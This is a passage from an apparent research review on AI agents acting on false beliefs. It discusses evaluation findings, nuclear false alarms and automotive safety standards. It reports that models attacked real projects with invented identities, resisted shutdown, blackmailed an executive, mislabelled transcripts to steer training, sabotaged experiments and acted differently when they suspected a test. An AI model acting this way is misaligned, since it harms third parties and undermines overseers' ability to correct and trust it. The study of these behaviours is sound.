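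A different incident provides the closest thing to an independent check. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise but deliberately connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

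Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found Mythos 5 often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated. The model continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. This is worse than Anthropic's result for the PyPI incident, where one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original plan. If AISI is right, correcting Mythos 5's belief about where it is will prevent only some of its attacks.

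## How can a mistaken agent be told from one that rationalises or has harmful goals?

A harmful action doesn't reveal the belief and the goal behind it, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same action. Suppose a software agent deletes a company's only copy of a file. It may have thought the file was a spare copy and wanted to free some space, or it may have known what the file was and wanted the company to lose it:

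| | Wants to protect the company's data | Wants to destroy the company's data |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the file is a spare copy | Deletes it to free space | Leaves it and looks for the original |
| Knows the file is the original | Keeps it | Deletes it |

An observer who sees only that an agent deleted an original file can't tell whether the agent mistook it for a copy or meant to do harm. Suppose 1 in 100 agents is a saboteur, and 1 in 10 agents of either kind mistakes the original for a copy. Well-meaning agents delete the file when they make this mistake, and saboteurs delete it when they don't. The chance of a deletion by a well-meaning agent is then 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and the chance of one by a saboteur is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so about 92 per cent of deletions are honest mistakes. But if only 1 in 100 agents mistakes the original for a copy, the two explanations are equally likely,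 and the deletion alone doesn't show which error rate is right.

### Why watching the agent for longer doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour leaves its goal open. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each state by how much the agent wants it, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. Everything that makes the agent fall short of its goals belongs to the planner, including biases, poor foresight and false beliefs. If π is the agent's policy, meaning the action it takes in every state, then:

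p(R) = π

For any policy π and reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof picks a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So even an observer who could predict everything the agent would ever do couldn't rule out any goal.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, they find that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows π. In another, it is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. A third takes any sensible pair (p, R) and replaces it with (−p, −R), so that the agent wants the opposite but acts against what it wants. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same,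 and the description is hardly longer. An agent that reliably protects files could equally be one that wants them gone and always fails.

These results assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

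Someone investigating a software agent needs assumptions too. They can reasonably start by assuming that the agent usually acts in ways that would serve its goals if its beliefs were true, and that evidence usually moves its beliefs in the right direction. They can also look at the agent's reasoning and activations, which the theorem doesn't cover, but then they have to assume which parts of them are beliefs.

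### Changing the evidence and keeping the task

Given those assumptions, the most useful test is to change the evidence and keep the task the same. The investigator reruns the agent from just before the deletion, with a line added to the folder listing to show that the file is the only copy:

| Agent | What it now believes | What it now does |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly mistaken | The file is the original | Keeps it |
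| Rationalising | The file is a copy and the new line is an error | Deletes it |
| Indifferent | The file is the original | Deletes it |

A saboteur already knew that the file was the original, so the new line should not change its behaviour. The opposite edit, adding evidence that the file is a spare copy, is more revealing because a saboteur should lose interest in deleting the file, while an honest agent would go ahead and delete it.

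The test needs many reruns because the same model can act differently each time. It also needs a control edit unrelated to copies. The evidence has to concern the relevant belief. For example, a notice forbidding access stopped most of Claude Opus 4.7's attacks, while more proof that the company was real did not.

An honest agent with a strong prior can fail this test. If it started out almost certain that the file was a copy, one line in a listing might hardly change its belief, and it would look like a rationaliser. To tell the two apart, the investigator can keep the evidence fixed and change which conclusion is convenient, which will change only the rationaliser's answer.

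In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label each transcript by whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the right label was always "non-compliant". In one condition, the researchers told the judge that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way. In another, they told it that developers would use the "compliant" transcripts for this instead. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time in the first condition and 16.7 per cent in the second. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent.

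Honest misreading can't explain such a large difference, because the transcripts were the same. Many judges wrote that the model had refused and then labelled it compliant anyway, so they didn't hold a false belief about what it had done. Others argued that refusing a harmful order counted as following a higher instruction, which is closer to rationalising. A stricter definition that ruled out this argument cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 per cent, and most of its other answers contained no valid label, usually because it declined to give one. The researchers had picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest.

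The evidence-change test is also unreliable if the agent suspects it is being tested. An agent that thinks the investigator planted the new line may behave well to impress the investigator, or carry on because it thinks no real file is at stake. Neither response shows what it would do with a real file. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* reports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along.

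### An agent that doesn't use what it knows

An agent may also update its belief but carry on as before because it fails to connect the belief with its choice. An investigator could mistake this for indifference. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure this failure in their grid experiment with gpt-oss-20b. The model saw the complete map before each of its 3,194 decisions, and had to fetch the key, pass through the locked door and reach a goal. They used probes on the model's activations to estimate probabilities for where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then estimated how much the model valued each situation by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the values that make an agent's observed choices most likely.

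They used the beliefs and values to split the expected loss from each move into two parts:

Δ = R + I

Here R is the belief-action gap, not a reward function: the value the model loses by not making the best move given its beliefs. I is the value it loses because it doesn't know the state for certain. Suppose the model believes there is an 80 per cent chance that going left at a junction is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and a 20 per cent chance that the values are swapped. If it knew which was true, it could always get 1. Given its beliefs, going left is worth 0.8 on average and going right 0.2. If it goes right, I is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and R is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so most of the loss comes from acting against its own beliefs.

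The researchers compared the model's moves after reasoning with moves they made it choose immediately:

| Average per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss (Δ) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became vaguer. But a gap of 0.288 remained after reasoning in the 2,465 decisions where the probes identified the state correctly both times.

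The model's answers to questions about the map also suggest that wrong beliefs weren't the main problem. In the decisions the researchers examined this way, the model's preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned, but an answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

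The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 45.2 per cent of the model's moves in situations withheld from training. If those values were wrong, a sensible move would look like a failure to act on the model's beliefs, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A separate experiment with a four-room map gives firmer evidence. The same method, applied to the same activations, predicted 45.4 per cent of the model's own moves but 96.0 per cent of the best moves. The activations therefore contained good information about the best move, but the model often chose another.

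### Testing twelve influences at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI changed the details of a situation on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They put 23 models in 11 simulated work settings where a model could do something its operators wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommended replacing the model. They randomly varied 12 features of these settings and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were "strategic", meaning they affected what the model stood to gain, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and its operators'. The other six included the date and instructions about whether to consult humans.

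They concentrated on changes because a single rate is hard to interpret. A model that resists shutdown in one scenario might have a general drive to preserve itself, or researchers might have found a prompt that could push it into almost anything. If the resistance disappears when they remove the threat and keep everything else, self-preservation becomes more plausible. They estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression:

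odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here b is the baseline for a given model and setting, and each c is the effect of one feature F. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and one of 33 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Strategic features accounted for roughly half of the explained variation in behaviour, and for 30 to 70 per cent in most models. Where giving the model a goal or setting up a conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92 per cent of the time. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* takes these results as evidence that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, writing that they built no explicit model of what the AI systems believed and that their work gives no direct evidence on questions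 such as whether the models were scheming.

One of the study's largest effects gives reason for caution. In one setting, a user asked the model to email an objection to an urgent purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always complied unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often held the email back and asked the user to clarify. The study counted this as misbehaviour because of the deadline, but it may have been a careful response to a tense situation.

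The feature most relevant to false beliefs was whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. An agent that misbehaves to bring about a particular outcome should be less likely to take an action that can't produce it, but this feature had little effect. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive the models' misbehaviour. They also admit that their cues were subtle and that they don't know whether the models noticed them. The result would be the same if a model wrongly believed that a useless action would work.

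Changing one feature could also affect beliefs the researchers hadn't meant to change. In three Claude 4.5 models, the features altered how often the models wrote that they were being tested. Whether humans reviewed the model's actions and whether those actions would work affected this rate about as much as threats and goal conflicts did.

### When a model calls its situation real

In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic compared what a model did with what it had written about its situation. Claude Opus 4 managed the email of a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Researchers told it to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent of 500 runs and that it was a test in 64.8 per cent, and took no position in the rest. It blackmailed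 the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test.

The correlation between the model saying it was in a test and holding back doesn't show that the belief caused the restraint, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself said. Something early in its reasoning may have affected both what it called the situation and what it did. For example, if the model began by noticing how conveniently the affair had come to light, it might be more likely both to suspect a test and to hold back. A model already inclined towards blackmail might also call the situation real because that fits the dramatic story it is writing. To show that the belief affected the model's behaviour, researchers would have to change the belief themselves. Anthropic also warns that the model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it believed.

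The relationship was reversed in the 2026 hacking incidents, where models did harm after calling the real internet a simulation. Both patterns could make sense, because a model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to behave well, while a model in a simulated hacking exercise may think the test requires hacking.

Lynch and colleagues don't repeat the comparison in their 2026 update, but they mention an experiment that gives better evidence of causation because researchers intervened in the model. When the researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought it was being evaluated, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. The effect was small, though, and suppressing one part of a model's activations may disturb others. In one of the update's new scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs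 where it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. There are too few runs to tell whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

### How much to trust each kind of evidence

A model's chain of thought is useful because the model writes it before acting, and it can influence the action. When Okcu and colleagues gave their model reasoning copied from a different decision, the model assigned a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that the copied reasoning had led to, and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made. But text can influence an action without being an accurate account of the reasons for it. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled already, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

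Omissions from a model's reasoning are also hard to interpret. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a company hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors and never mentioned fraud in its reasoning. It had read a record of the payment and a lawyer's instruction to wait for approval. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the run where it helped.

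Follow-up questions can make a mistaken agent appear to have known the truth all along, because it may work out the answer only when asked. On a set of 15 positions, Okcu and colleagues' model answered every question about neighbouring walls correctly, but probes of its activations during the original decisions were less accurate. The model may not have worked out some of the answers when it made those decisions. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers told it that its answer was private.

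Activation probes avoid the problem of leading questions, but the model may not use the information they detect. Okcu and colleagues pushed their model's activations in a direction associated with a particular move, and the model made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than after a random push.

Edited reruns are the best evidence of the four, because the investigator controls what the agent sees and can count what it then does. They require a full record of the session and access to the same model, which outsiders often lack. They are better at showing which evidence changes an action than at explaining why an action stays the same. Explaining why it stays the same usually requires evidence of what the agent believed at the time, such as its chain of thought.

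### Does it matter whether the agent was mistaken?

One reason to tell a mistaken agent from one with harmful goals is that they need very different fixes. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent caught putting a bug in the code that monitors it. This looks like scheming, but the agent might just be confused. Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied a real case, in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation, but they traced it to confusion, so training the models to care less about survival would probably not have helped.

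A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?* objects that there may be no underlying motive to find. In one of the article's test environments, whether the model cheated depended largely on how much it reasoned about the task itself in its first few paragraphs, before it had done anything. The reader thinks chance sets the model on a course that then shapes everything it does. If so, the question of the model's underlying motive may have no general answer, although it would still be useful to know what sets the model on the harmful course.

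A different view is that acting with reckless confidence is itself a fault of alignment, whatever the agent believed. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted by Lynch and colleagues, supports something like this. It warns that a model may reason its way to an unusual action through plausible-looking steps, and says that a model considering departing from its instructions "should err on the side of the most cautious action available". Anthropic's later assessment of the hacking incidents also treats recklessness as a fault in the models.

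Suppose that deleting the wrong file would cost the company 1,000 and checking would cost 1. If an agent is 99 per cent sure it has the right file, deleting it without checking has an expected cost of 10 (0.01 × 1,000), so the agent should check. An agent that skips the check may be more than 99.9 per cent sure, or it may be 99 per cent sure but give the company's losses less than a tenth of the weight it gives to the cost of checking. An observer can't tell overconfidence from lack of concern from the skipped check alone. It would help to see whether the agent also skips checks when a mistake would ruin only its own task. An overconfident agent would, but an agent that cares only about its task would check.

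Not every confident error is misalignment. A program as simple as MCAS had no way to allow for its sensor being wrong, and an agent that checks carefully but is misled by a forged record hasn't been reckless. But if an agent knows an error would be serious and could easily check, yet doesn't, it has a fault that correcting one belief won't remove, because it is likely to act just as carelessly on the next false belief.

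## How large could the harm become?

A false belief can cause a catastrophe if the agent controls something that many people depend on, its action can't be undone, and nobody has time to intervene. Suppose an agent operates a dam and wrongly believes that everyone has left the valley below. It opens the floodgates to relieve pressure on the dam, and the water reaches the first village in 20 minutes. If the agent could only recommend opening the gates, an engineer might phone the village first. If the water took six hours to arrive, someone could close the gates and warn people.

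Most of the software incidents so far lacked at least one of these conditions. For example, DataTalks.Club lost its course platform for a day, but AWS had a copy of the database and nobody's life depended on the platform. The harm can also become very large if many agents make the same mistake at once, even if each controls little.

### A thousand agents with the same false belief

Suppose 1,000 agents each manage the stock of one pharmacy. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of wrongly believing that it has plenty of insulin, so on average one agent a day makes this mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is:

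Σₖ₌₁₀¹⁰⁰⁰ C(1000, k) · 0.001ᵏ · 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0000001

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of 1,000. The result is about one in ten million. If the agents instead share every error, perhaps because they all read the same faulty database, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each day that all 1,000 are wrong at once. Between these extremes, a shared fault might account for only a tenth of each agent's risk:

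| Cause of the errors | Chance of ten or more errors in a day | Chance of at least one such day in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 1 in 10 million | 0.004% |
| One tenth shared | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% |
| Fully shared | 1 in 1,000 | 31% |

The average is one error a day in all three cases. But a company that tested the fully shared agents for 90 days would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no errors, so the most dangerous arrangement would probably look the safest.

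Patients whose pharmacy runs out of insulin can go to another one, unless every pharmacy has run out. A thousand errors on one day can therefore do far more damage than a thousand errors spread over three years. But people would notice a shared failure quickly, and a single repair might fix every agent.

Buying agents from several companies may not make their errors independent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as models get larger and more capable.

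### False alarms of nuclear attack

False reports from military warning systems have long been a problem because there is very little time to correct them before someone acts. The cases below involved conventional computers and human decisions rather than AI, but they show what can stop a false report from causing a catastrophe.

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet missile attack somehow got into the live displays of NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for such attacks. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the false attack also appeared at other command posts. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

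The same briefing quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, about a phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Brzezinski first heard that 250 missiles were on their way, then 2,200. He believed the warning, and did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates places the call in November 1979, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to June 1980.

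A faulty 46-cent chip caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

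The officers on duty soon concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts' screens showed conflicting information. The system was designed to let officers compare satellite and radar data. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars track the missile itself, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false detections in both.

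NORAD's officers could not see the false warnings on their own screens because their data took a different route. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that engineers had changed the software to catch the error, but the error happened again on 6 June and the crews started their engines again. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

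Hart and Goldwater, both US senators, concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Starting the engines was a reversible precaution, and an attack would have required many more decisions. GAO, the US government's audit office, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' conclusion seems right for those two days in June, but the danger depended partly on the circumstances. As the National Security Archive notes, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have done something worse if the alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

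On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The alarm came at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* reports that he decided it was a false alarm and did not pass it on.

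According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the warning because he thought the United States would begin a war with a barrage of missiles rather than five, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing unusual. The first reason was a prior assumption that could have been wrong. The radar was better evidence, but it could confirm or refute the warning only some minutes after a launch. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the warning.

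### The Patriot missile in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units twice mistook friendly jets for missiles and shot them down. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed the computer and fired, killing both airmen on the jet. Ten days later, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

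A British board of inquiry into the first case found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot unit lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

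Officers in the nuclear alarms could check the warning against other sensors while taking only reversible steps, but the Patriot crew had little to check their warning against and could not recall their missile after firing it.

### Can misjudged risks cause "black swans"?

A black swan is a rare event with very severe consequences. People usually explain such events by saying that the world changed unexpectedly. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, propose that they can also happen in an unchanging world if people misjudge both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. They define such an event by two conditions:

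R − u(R) < −C

0 < P < ε, but the perceived probability is 0

Here R is the true value of the outcome, a large loss, and u(R) is the value the agent perceives. C is a large number, so the agent has to think the loss is much smaller than it is. P is the true probability, which must be below some small number ε.

Suppose an agent saves 1 unit a day by skipping a safety check, but each time risks a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a million units. The expected loss is 10 units a day, so the agent should do the check. It will skip the check if it thinks the loss is impossible, or if it gets the probability right but thinks the loss would be only 50,000 units, an expected loss of 0.5 a day. Experience is unlikely to correct either mistake, because the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of skipping the check every day for 27 years without an accident.

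Lee and colleagues prove that more data won't necessarily correct an agent's false beliefs. The agent's estimates can converge on the world as it perceives it, while the difference between that world and the real one stays above some minimum. This resembles Berk's result for misspecified models. But Lee and colleagues' formula for the minimum is positive only if the agent seriously underestimates some losses less than half as large as the worst possible one, so it gives no positive minimum for an agent that misjudges only the most extreme losses. The proof also assumes that the agent always distorts what it sees in the same way, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns to see more accurately.

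The evidence that people misjudge rare losses in this way is mixed, even within the paper. In one example, most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. They give the rare loss too much weight, whereas a black swan occurs only when people give a rare loss no weight at all.

The paper's main historical example is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues argue that only investors' perceptions changed in the 72 hours before the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so a change in investors' perceptions is a change in the bank's environment. Lee and colleagues also show that any black swan can be classed as arising in an unchanging world if the period is short enough, so their distinction depends partly on the choice of period.

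Their hypothesis is still useful because it explains how an agent could ignore a disaster that was possible all along. It doesn't show how often this happens, and they didn't test it on any AI system.

### Industrial accident or wrong goal?

Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI is more likely to cause harm by accident or by competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears of the second kind assume a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", although humans are intelligent and often inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

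Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times and is wrong every time. If it always picks B, its error is all bias. If it picks different wrong answers, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues expect failures dominated by bias to look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, and those dominated by variance to look like industrial accidents.

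Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

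In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. One difficulty is that questions needing long reasoning are also harder. Hägele and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

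*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the Hot Mess paper's measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A reply in the discussion of the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* predicts that coherent systems will outcompete incoherent ones in the market. If so, developers will have good reason to remove much of the variance.

Bias and variance can't settle the dispute, because false beliefs can cause consistent errors without a harmful goal. If every copy of an agent reads the same outdated file and deletes the same live database, the error is all bias, even though the deletion is an accident. Mythos 5's attack through PyPI wasn't nonsensical either, and as far as Anthropic could tell, it wasn't aimed at a hidden goal.

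The measure is more informative about shared errors. If an agent's errors vary between attempts, a thousand copies are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day. The results are therefore mildly reassuring about long tasks, but only if the copies don't share a source of false information.

Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion, because they think their tasks had well-specified goals. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, that fault would become the main source of error as models become more capable and other errors disappear. So even if accidents are the main danger from today's agents, wrong goals could become the main danger once agents are much more capable.

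### Fewer mistakes, but more power

A more capable agent can have fewer false beliefs and still do more harm because of them, since people give more capable agents more to control. If an agent makes half as many mistakes but each does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by 50 per cent.

Longer tasks can have a similar effect. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 693 steps. If users respond by lengthening its tasks from 69 steps to 693, about half of the tasks will still contain an error, and the agent may do much more before anyone checks the result. This assumes that the agent never corrects itself. A more capable agent might notice its error partway through and repair the damage, unless the damage is irreversible.

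Evidence about which effect is larger is sparse and mixed. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 caused severe harm far more often than the older Opus 4.6, but also much more often than its own successor, Mythos 5.1. Recklessness, as well as false beliefs, contributed to those results. No study cited here measures both how often agents act on false beliefs and how much their access is growing. The answer also depends on the people who deploy agents, who could keep an agent's access the same when its accuracy improves.

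## What reduces the harm?

Designers can intervene at several points between an agent's false belief and the harm it causes. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot thinks a lift has arrived, but the doors have opened onto an empty shaft. A sensor pointed at the floor would detect the drop. If the robot recorded its reasons, it might notice that it had inferred the lift's arrival only from the doors opening. It might have learned from an earlier fault that the doors can open by mistake. A rule could make it test the floor before rolling forward, however sure it was. A barrier across the shaft would stop it if everything else failed.

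These measures change the robot's observations, beliefs, revisions, actions and environment. The rule and the barrier work even if the robot never doubts its beliefs.

### Cars that are dangerous without being broken

Car makers handle malfunctions in a car's electronics under ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that assumes the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when everything does work as intended, and attributes them to "functional insufficiencies". Some are gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. Others are limits on performance, such as a sensor's short range.

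An insufficiency does no harm until a "triggering condition" activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The system's inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description well. The car recorded no sensor failures, but its specification had a gap because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It covers remote workers too if their answers affect a vehicle's decisions, like the one who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

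The boundary between the two standards isn't always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places most hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and environmental problems such as dirt on a radar cover under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both, so if a different team applies each standard, each team could leave the problem to the other.

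*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps that ISO 21448 requires. Developers specify the system, identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for insufficiencies and triggers, and change the design where necessary. Finally, they test the known dangerous scenarios, estimate the risk from unknown ones, and keep monitoring the cars after release.

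The unknown scenarios are the hardest to address because developers can't list them, but they can search for them in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates obstacle layouts, runs a navigation system through them and flags any layout in which the system breaks a safety limit. It builds the layouts from conditions such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views. This kind of search can find surprising combinations of those conditions, but it will miss any hazard that its layouts can't include.

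Road tests can reveal hazards that nobody has described, but they take enormous distances. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose human drivers cause one such collision every million kilometres. If the system's errors are independent and occur at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in d million kilometres is:

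P(no errors) = e⁻ᵈ

This falls to 5 per cent when d is about 3, so the developer needs about 3 million kilometres without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the system is good enough. If the benchmark were one event in 200 million kilometres, the developer would need about 600 million. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that this kind of calculation gives infeasible targets for highly automated cars, and that none of the alternatives they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

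A software update can also make earlier test results irrelevant. Waymo's cars began to misjudge the intentions of school bus drivers after an update in August 2025, so kilometres driven before then could not have revealed that mistake. This is a good reason to keep monitoring cars on the road, as the standard requires, although monitoring finds some problems only after they have endangered people.

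*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how developers should turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for each component, as the standard tells them to do. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

Developers can also restrict where and when a car drives itself, but a simple restriction may be too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) found that a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of the six driving scenarios it tested, and proposes a separate limit for each scenario. But the car would then have to identify which scenario it is in, and it could get that wrong too.

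### Which observations does an agent need?

An agent can succeed without knowing most facts about its surroundings, so adding sensors doesn't always reduce harm. In *Framing Relevance*, Rakow gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down if people want to cross, whatever colour their shirts are. The number of people doesn't affect this decision either, but it matters if the car is also meant to save time, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker.

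Rakow defines a combination of observations, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if removing any part of it would make the agent do worse. An engineer can test this with a model of the world and a ranked list of the agent's goals. An algorithm first works out the best result that an agent with full access to the truth could achieve. It then searches for a way of forming beliefs that would let the real agent, with its limited sensors, do equally well. If none exists, the agent lacks something relevant. Otherwise, the engineer can remove a sensor or a fact and run the test again.

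The test compares results, so an agent with false beliefs can pass it. In one of Rakow's examples, ego's sensor permanently swaps red and blue, and ego is also wrong about which colour means that it should turn. It sees a slow blue car as red, wrongly believes that it should not turn in front of red cars, and correctly drives on. Because the two errors cancel out, a mechanic who repaired only the sensor could cause a crash. Ego would then see the slow car as blue and turn into its path.

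The method's main weakness is that it tests the agent against a model the designers wrote. If they forgot to include ambulances, the algorithm will report that the agent doesn't need to recognise them. Rakow acknowledges that no such model will match reality and leaves the unknown differences to future work.

### Keeping a record of beliefs

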